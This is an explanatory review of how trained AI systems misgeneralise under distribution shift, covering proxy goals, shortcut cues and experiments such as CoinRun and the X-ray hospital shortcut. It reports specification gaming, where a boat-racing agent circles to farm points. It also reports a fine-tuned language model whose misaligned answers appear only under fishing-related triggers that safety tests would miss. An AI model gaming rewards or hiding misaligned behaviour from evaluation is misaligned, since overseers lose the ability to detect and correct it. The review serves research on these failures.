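# How the features and goals of trained systems change between training and deployment

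## What a trained system takes from training and what changes in deployment

A machine-learning system acquires its behaviour in training, where an algorithm adjusts it until it does well on a set of examples or tasks. In deployment, when people put the system to use, it encounters situations that differ from those in training. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they describe situations unlike those in training as off-distribution. A system can behave well throughout training and badly after such a shift, even though its internals have not changed. Sometimes it loses its competence. In other cases it stays competent but works towards something its designers never intended. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin.

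Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some attribute it to the training data, others to a goal the system has acquired, and others to the way any perceiver depends on its surroundings. Comparing these explanations requires careful definitions, because words such as "feature" and "goal" have several meanings in this field.

### How training selects cues

Most current systems are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the network makes a mistake during training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance, and that no programmer writes rules for the task. Over many examples, the network learns to pick out patterns that help it produce the right output. In an image model,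 the early layers might respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces.

Those patterns are features, a word that also covers properties of the input itself, such as an object's colour. Because a network can represent a property without using it, a narrower term is useful. An effective feature is a property of the input that affects what the system does in a given environment. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) measure something close to this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They shuffle one property, such as colour, across a set of test images, leave the others alone, and record how far accuracy falls. If it doesn't fall, the network's answers don't depend on colour, though its layers may still represent it.

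In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts and a program scores the result with a number called a reward, rather than giving the agent correct answers to copy. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to increase the reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of this kind in small mazes. An agent received an image of the maze and got +1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. If the maze contains no other object, the agent earns the same reward whether its policy is to head for red things, for crosses, or for anything that isn't wall or floor. The reward correctly goes to the behaviour the designers wanted, but it doesn't determine which of these policies the agent learns.

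Large language models go through both kinds of training. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and developers then refine them with chosen examples and rewards.

In all these cases training favours whatever predicts success. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts the thing that matters in a given environment, and training can measure it only in the training environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an odder case in a language model. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct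 answer is 5+8=13." The model plainly has the sum right, and the paper's explanation is that some feature of the prompt triggered a habit of rebuttal learned in training.

The intended goal is what the designers meant the system to pursue, and a proxy is something that accompanied that goal in training but may not do so elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal that best explains an agent's observed behaviour, whatever its designers trained it for. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. If its behaviour in the new setting is incompetent and serves no goal, that is a capability failure.

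### Two kinds of distribution shift

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct output. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits into two factors,

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

which are how often the input turns up and how likely each output is to be correct given that input. Either factor can change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same: $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x)$, while $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid x)$. An example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) ranks covariate shift as the easiest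 shift to tackle without additional training or processing.

In concept shift, $P(x)$ stays the same and $P(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, an office might start doing business with a firm whose newsletters its spam filter used to discard. The same messages keep arriving, but their correct label has changed from spam to not spam.

The split between a change in the inputs and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ is not always clear. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that deployment may bring inputs that never occurred in training. The training distribution does not determine $P(y \mid x)$ for those inputs, so whether the relation has changed there is undefined. They therefore pair deployment inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels within each pair. This gives a definite number but requires choosing a measure of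 distance.

The classification also depends on what $x$ represents. In the example of the cow on the beach, if $x$ is the whole photograph, $P(x)$ has changed but $P(y \mid x)$ has not, since anyone who looks at the picture will call it a cow. If $x$ is only the background colour, $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, because the label "cow" is now more likely given sand. For a network that uses only background colour, this is therefore a concept shift, even though the task looks the same to a person who sees the whole image.

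### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a system has to choose between two equally common answers and has two cues to go on. The cue its designers intended is right 90% of the time everywhere. An incidental cue is right 95% of the time in training and 10% of the time in deployment. Their errors are independent, so whether one cue is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of cases of each type:

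| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 85.5% | 9% |
| Only the intended cue right | 4.5% | 81% |
| Only the incidental cue right | 9.5% | 1% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.5% | 9% |

When the cues agree, following either one gives the same answer. They disagree in 14% of training cases, and the incidental cue is right in about 68% of those. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to always follow the incidental cue and ignore the intended one. With the same weights, that rule scores 95% in training and 10% in deployment. A rule that followed the intended cue would have scored 90% in both, but it looks five points worse during training, and nothing in the training data gives a reason to prefer it.

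A system that had broken down and was guessing would be right about 50% of the time, far more than the 10% seen here. This system still detects the incidental cue as reliably as before and acts on it, but the cue now usually points to the wrong answer.

Arjovsky and colleagues created nearly this situation with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could give the right answer only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green, making colour match the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The same kind of network, trained and tested on grey images, scored about 73% in both. Using colour alone would have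 scored 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the first network evidently relied mostly on colour.

A network can come to rely on an incidental cue even when another cue predicts better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a cue predicts from how easily a network can extract it. In one set-up, the main cue was right 90% of the time and a shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. The effect was slight in linear models but appeared in networks with a single layer of nonlinear units, and almost all networks deployed today have at least one such layer.

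The amount of data matters as well. Marty and colleagues model training as a search for the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's predictions cost compared with the true probabilities. When $N$ is small, the cost of describing the rule dominates and simple cues win. When $N$ is large, the more predictive cue wins however complicated it is. In the two-cue example, a rule that uses only the incidental cue saves about 0.18 bits per example over a rule that uses only the intended one. If it took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would take over at roughly 5,500 examples.

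More training data helps when the intended cue is complicated but predicts best, and hurts when a complicated incidental cue predicts best. Marty and colleagues tested this on a variant of the coloured digits. The dataset sizes at which their formula predicted that networks would switch cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched. Their theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but networks near a switching point blend features from different rules.

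### What can change while the weights stay fixed

Developers often continue training a system after release to fix problems that come up in use, as Bengio and colleagues describe. These updates change the weights, so any resulting change in behaviour is easy to explain. Changes in behaviour are more puzzling when the weights stay the same. Even then, at least four things can change.

One thing that can change in deployment is the link between a cue and its target. In the digit experiment, the network responded to red and green just as it had in training, but each colour now went with the opposite label.

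The objects that trigger a response can also change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze, and then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. It was applying an old response to a new object, not responding to a reversed cue, and the training reward had not distinguished between pursuing yellow objects and pursuing lines. Langosco and colleagues count the result as goal misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the agent was supposed to collect lines. The preference for colour is not general either. Brown and Young's agents, which trained on goals in three colours and four shapes, tended to carry shape over to new objects more strongly than colour.

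More subtly, an internal representation may change its meaning. Researchers look for linear directions in a network's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input) that they interpret as representing a concept. To find one, they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted probes for factuality to Google's Gemma 3 model, using yes/no questions with true and false answers. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious and applied the same probes at successive points. The probes still worked on basic science questions, but their classifications reversed on questions tied to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. They now classified the answers that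 the researchers had marked as factual as non-factual.

The inversions may mean that the model changed which statements it represents as true. Or the direction may never have represented factuality in general, only something that coincided with it in the probe's training data, in which case the probe is another system that relies on an unreliable cue. Lampinen and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest version of this second reading, that the probe just tracks which answer the model is about to give. They included in the probe's training a prompt that tells the model to give the opposite of its real answers, and the inversions remained.

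Lastly, a system may have learned several behaviours and show different ones in different contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on a set of recipes. A fifth were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. When a user then mentioned being bored on a road trip, none of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not want. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt shares features with the misaligned training data. Both behaviours were in the weights from the end of training, but a safety test that never mentioned fish or the sea would have found only the aligned behaviour.

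These changes may be hard to tell apart from outputs alone, and one can cause another. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations they studied shift because the conversation cues the model to play a role. If so, the direction changes meaning as the context brings out a different learned behaviour.

### Four views of the failures

On one view, training leaves an agent with a proxy goal that it keeps pursuing competently in situations where that goal no longer matches the intended one. Langosco and colleagues supplied the first experiments for this view. Murray and colleagues develop a view for language models that requires no such goal, only that the system has faithfully learned unreliable cues in its training data. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes its name from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an organism can sense, act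 on and care about. It holds that features are relative to an environment, because the constraints under which a system develops and operates determine its representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by contrast, conjectures that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and as their data and tasks become more varied.

These views overlap, and experiments could test some of the points on which they differ. One is whether an agent's behaviour in new settings is consistent enough for a goal to predict it better than a list of cues would. Another is whether a language model keeps one set of goals across contexts or switches between several. Even if capable networks do converge on the same features, they may not use them for the same purposes, since a network in the two-cue example could represent both cues perfectly and still follow the wrong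 one. It is also an open question whether training in many environments, where an incidental cue is more reliable in some than in others, can guarantee that a system stops relying on that cue.

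## The view that a system carries a learned proxy goal with it

On this view, a system learns something in training that works like a goal, and keeps it in deployment. As long as the learned goal and the intended one lead to the same actions, both earn the same reward, so training can't separate them. When they lead to different actions, the system still has its skills but uses them to pursue the learned goal instead of the intended one.

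The best argument for the view is how much it predicts. When researchers move the coin, the CoinRun agent still gets past the obstacles, dodges the enemies and reaches the end of the level, usually without the coin. Someone who knew only that the agent's surroundings had changed could predict almost nothing about that run, but could predict most of it by also assuming that the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level.

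Researchers had discussed the idea informally since at least 2016, but the first experiments on it date from 2022. Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement-learning agents in simple video games, while Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to other kinds of learning systems. Both groups distinguish it from an older problem, specification gaming, in which the reward itself is wrong. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle, crash and catch fire because this scored more than finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward used in training is good, but the agent would do badly on that same reward in deployment.

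### How to tell a goal from a breakdown

Langosco and colleagues adapted a test for whether behaviour serves a goal from earlier work by their co-author Laurent Orseau, because they needed to separate goal misgeneralisation from capability failure. The test compares two families of explanation for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of where a system went and what it did there. In one, the system is an "agent", which acts to increase some reward $R$. In the other, it is a "device", which has no goal and follows a fixed rule $d$ for turning observations into actions.

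Each family has many members, since there are many possible rewards and many possible rules. The method therefore gives each member a prior weight $\eta$, multiplies that by the probability of the trajectory if this member were the true one, and adds up the results:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

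These sums are the agent mixture and the device mixture. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is how often rule $d$ would produce the trajectory. Computing $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ requires a model of how something that pursues $R$ behaves. A popular choice makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so trajectories with more reward are much more likely.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the reward is low and the device mixture wins, the failure is one of capability. When the agent mixture wins, Bayes' rule also shows which goals are most plausible,

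$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),$$

and the reward with the most weight is the best candidate for the behavioural objective.

A goal can be a far shorter description of behavior than a rule that specifies each move separately. Suppose something walks 20 steps through a maze with 400 open squares, along the only direct route to one of them. If all destinations are equally likely beforehand, the chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 400, and the destination determines the route. If a rule instead assigns each square an arbitrary move in one of four directions, the chance that it gets all 20 moves right is about one in a trillion.

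Langosco and colleagues checked the test on four sets of paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led to a goal in its usual place, some to the usual place after the goal had moved, and some to the goal wherever it was. For each of these three sets, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the paths came from an agent. The fourth set imitated a system that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere, and the probability fell to 0.07. So the test can distinguish a system pursuing the wrong goal from one that has broken down, but the researchers had scripted these paths. They did not run the calculation on any of their game-playing agents, because it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and a sensible prior over goals is hard to define. Instead, they watched what the agents did in the games and proposed a goal that fitted.

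They also give two conditions that must hold before this kind of failure can occur. The training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn robust skills, since otherwise it memorises sequences of actions that break down anywhere else. And there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new environment. Neither condition is demanding. Almost every real task needs varied training, and complicated environments are full of proxies. (The authors' own example is human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced creatures that care about food and love.)

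The conditions don't guarantee the failure, however. Whether it happens depends mostly on which goals are easiest to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress.

### CoinRun, and how much variety is enough

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, beside a wall. When they then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it.

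Any agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent collected a coin it couldn't see. The agents that had always trained with the coin at the end collected it more often than this baseline, so they were still somewhat attracted to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no attraction. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

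A small change to training seemed to fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became far more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level. Their agent then found coins wherever they were placed.

Later work suggests that the 2% figure does not hold generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal called for different behaviour. In two of the games, agents kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Agents can keep the proxy because it loses them little reward when the two goals rarely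 conflict. If a level is worth at most 1 point and the proxy fails in 1% of levels, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, and training may well stop that close to the best possible score.

This strengthens the view, because these agents kept pursuing the proxy even after encountering levels that penalised it. It is also a reason to look for such levels deliberately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that repeatedly train an agent on the levels where its score falls furthest short of the best achievable. In the game where the cheese is usually in a corner, all of these methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels were revealing. They were less reliable in a more complicated game, where the shortfall is hard to estimate.

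### Corners, colours and keys

The other games in the 2022 experiments involve different kinds of proxy. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained further agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, so it was no longer always in the corner during training. The agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on location until it was quite large.

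In a second maze, where location was not a factor, an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time ($n = 102$). This result is consistent with the agent having the goal "yellow things" but does not establish it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is not quite right. They first noticed that the agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for yellow may have been a failure to see the line. They then built a simpler maze without this flaw, trained more than 1,000 agents in it, and found that most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

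The reason is that an agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. An agent that uses the green grid will also respond to a green line, while one that uses the red grid will go for the gem. Which grid an agent came to rely on was arbitrary and could change when the researchers altered only the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and its sequence of training levels. This doesn't explain everything, because an agent's choice between a green line and a red one accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred green lines to red lines, and red lines to yellow gems.

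This result only partly supports the proxy-goal view. As the view predicts, most of the agents remained competent in the new mazes and many had strong preferences. But the preferences concerned brightness in one grid of numbers, a property people have no everyday word for, and an observer who watched only the original test would have named the wrong goal.

In the last game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce, and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which are displayed in a corner of the screen. Collecting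 keys is a proxy that serves as a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and the agent kept pursuing it after it had stopped being useful.

### Two proxies from one training run

All of these agents learned by a method that trains two components together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the actor chooses the moves. Training adjusts the actor towards moves that turn out better than the critic estimated, so one might expect the two to end up with the same goal.

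Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by giving the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, possibly the same one as the actor.

One experiment tested whether an agent's actor and critic had learned the same proxy by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had also learned to prefer that spot, it should have stopped there or come back. It walked through the wall and kept going right every time it got that far ($n = 114$). The actor had learned to move right, while the critic valued being next to the wall.

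This supports the view in one way, because the experiment ruled out a rival description of the actor's goal (running to the wall) that fitted all the earlier behaviour. It also shows that a single training run can produce more than one goal. Correcting the critic would therefore not necessarily correct the behaviour, because an actor could still learn its own proxy from a critic that valued the coin properly.

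### A definition that covers more than agents in games

The agent and device mixtures apply only to reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues wanted a definition for any learning system. They call a system capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well there. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

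The broader definition adds the requirement that the system could have achieved the intended goal. If a colour change made the coin in a CoinRun level unrecognisable to the network, an agent that ran past it to the end would earn a low reward and look goal-directed, which satisfies the definition of Langosco and colleagues. Under the broader definition, this might count as a capability failure, because no small adjustment would make the agent collect a coin it can't detect. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a later formal definition that similarly requires robust capability for another goal and very poor results on the intended one.

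The clearest example from Shah and colleagues uses an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a landscape of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The reward never depended directly on following the partner, although a side task in training involved predicting where the partner was.

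Then the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bad guide and kept losing reward, even though its inputs included its recent rewards, which it could have used to detect the mistake. In a separate test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The same agent can thus fail competently or incompetently, and here the competent failure was worse. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned about 0 or 1, whereas following the bad guide led to a large negative score.

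Shah and colleagues' language-model example is more debatable. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, and the model asked for both values and then answered. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This fits their definition, since Gopher can plainly do the sum, but it's hard to see what is gained by calling the behavior a goal rather than a habit.

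A system's own success can also shift the conditions it faces. In one grid game, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, learned to value shields. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

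Continued learning doesn't necessarily prevent the problem either. In another game, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent never stopped learning, but it cut down nearly all the trees as soon as it became skilled, and it took a long time to learn to chop sparingly. In a version of the game where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every one.

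Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of these examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Why better planning can make the failure worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a more capable system may not cope better with new situations if its goal is wrong, contrary to what engineers usually expect. They consider a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ predicts the next state from the previous state and action, and a reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t)$ predicts how much reward each state brings. The system uses the transition model to predict where various courses of action would lead, then picks the one that the reward model rates highest.

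Suppose the reward model is biased and rates keys above opened chests. While the transition model is poor, the system's plans often fail, and it may open some chests by accident. Improving the transition model reduces these capability failures, and the system now collects useless keys very efficiently. Any improvement that leaves the reward model unchanged has this effect, which is why Ngo and colleagues warn that methods that normally help a system generalise could do nothing or do harm.

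This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies most clearly to systems in which the two models are separate. The agents in the 2022 games were single networks with no explicit planner. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far such networks plan internally, although they cite evidence that the ingredients of planning can appear. The experiment with the bad guide fits their argument, because the agent relied on its skill at navigation to do so badly, but the experimenters did not vary the agent's ability to plan.

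Greater capability can also have the opposite effect, because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a more capable system would be better at finding the rare training situations in which a proxy fails. Which effect is larger would depend on whether developers used the extra capability to search for such situations as well as in the agent itself.

### Whether there is a goal at all

The main objection is that none of these experiments shows that a system learned a goal, or which goal it learned. Hadshar argues that researchers observe behaviour, which might come from a simple rule that happens to resemble the pursuit of a goal. She adds that every example she found came from a demonstration, often with a crude difference between training and test, and that none had caused harm outside the laboratory.

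She also doubts that the split between goals and capabilities is clear in practice. One example is a system that learned to diagnose skin cancer from photographs in which malignant growths often appeared next to a ruler. Shah and colleagues are willing to say it competently pursues the goal of detecting rulers, but a hospital would say it can't diagnose cancer. Langosco and colleagues concede that the split is hard to draw for systems that only classify. They chose reinforcement learning partly because it has a natural dividing line, where capabilities are roughly an understanding of how the environment works and goals are roughly an idea of what earns reward.

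The reply to the main objection is that the definitions do not require a goal inside the system. For Langosco and colleagues, a system has a behavioural objective if some goal explains its behaviour better than goalless rules do. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. Hadshar herself mentions a version of this reply, which is that a capable system is misaligned in practice if it acts as though it had the wrong goal, whatever is going on inside it.

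This way of thinking comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea as how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For example, if a mouse must go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based model gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

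The measure makes the reply precise but also shows its limits. If goals can be about the system's own actions, such as "press left, then right", any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, so the result is meaningful only if one chooses sensibly what the goal may be about. MacDermott and colleagues also note that the score describes behaviour in one set of situations and can change in others. A high score in training is therefore no evidence about which goal will predict the system's behaviour in deployment. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" would all score well. The reply supports the claim that the agents behaved as if they had a goal, but identifying that goal requires further tests, like the permeable wall or the green line that Ramanauskas and Şimşek put in place of the red one.

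Researchers can now also study these systems from the inside. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mouse agents that Langosco's group had trained, in this case with the cheese always in a five-by-five region of squares in the upper right. Halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activations tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced those activations with ones from a maze with its cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with its cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. By setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, they could often send the mouse to the matching spot in the maze, though not to every spot.

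This is about as direct as evidence for an internal goal gets, because part of the network represents a target and moving the represented target moves the mouse. But that target is the cheese, the intended goal, in an agent known for going to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The outcome depended on the layout, and above all on how close the cheese was. With three measurements of distance, Mini and colleagues could predict it in 82.4% of mazes. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

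## The view that the failures come from unreliable cues in the training data

If a maze-solving network has several goals and the distances in the maze determine which one it pursues, the word "goal" may add little to the explanation. Someone who knew how the network responds to each distance could predict the mouse's route without mentioning goals. Some researchers explain the failures in general this way. In their view, a system learns whatever correlations its training data contain, including accidental ones, and it behaves oddly in deployment because it still relies on those correlations in new conditions. They explain a failure by looking for the cue that triggered it and the training examples that linked the behaviour to that cue.

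This view is attractive partly because developers can search their training data, change it and train again, whereas nobody can directly delete a goal from a network.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

The idea predates today's language models, and one of its best-documented cases comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

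Much of the higher score came from recognizing where an X-ray was taken, not from signs of disease in the lungs. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranked X-rays only by their hospital system scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each system separately, so that an X-ray's origin was no help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the system.

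Zech and colleagues then changed the correlation and left the rest alone. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When the rate was 5% in both systems, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. So a stronger accidental correlation made the network look much better at home and probably made it worse elsewhere. ("Probably" because Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, which makes the scores there imprecise.)

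### Non-robust features and shortcuts

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use reliable patterns that, unlike a metal token, are invisible to people. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Many researchers regarded these errors as flaws in the networks.

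Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, and write the correct label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

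A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. Ordinary training rewards a network for using features that meet the first condition, whether or not they meet the second.

To show that such features exist in real photographs, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture imperceptibly so that a trained network assigned it to some other class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones. It classified 63.3% correctly when they chose the new classes at random, and 43.7% even when they used a fixed rule that consistently matched everything a person could see in the training pictures with the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training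 gave 95.3%.

This is strong evidence that the network was responding to something real in the data, but it is less clear that the data alone explain the result. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of features with three training methods that don't use labels, such as predicting the hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy of full images under their worst method, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. What a network learns from its data therefore also depends on the training method.

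By then, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) had made "shortcut" the standard term. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data and fails under other conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, or counted white pixels (the moons were smaller), but it used location, and could only guess when the objects moved. Here too, the data did not fully explain the failure, because a convolutional network, which responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, could not have learned this shortcut.

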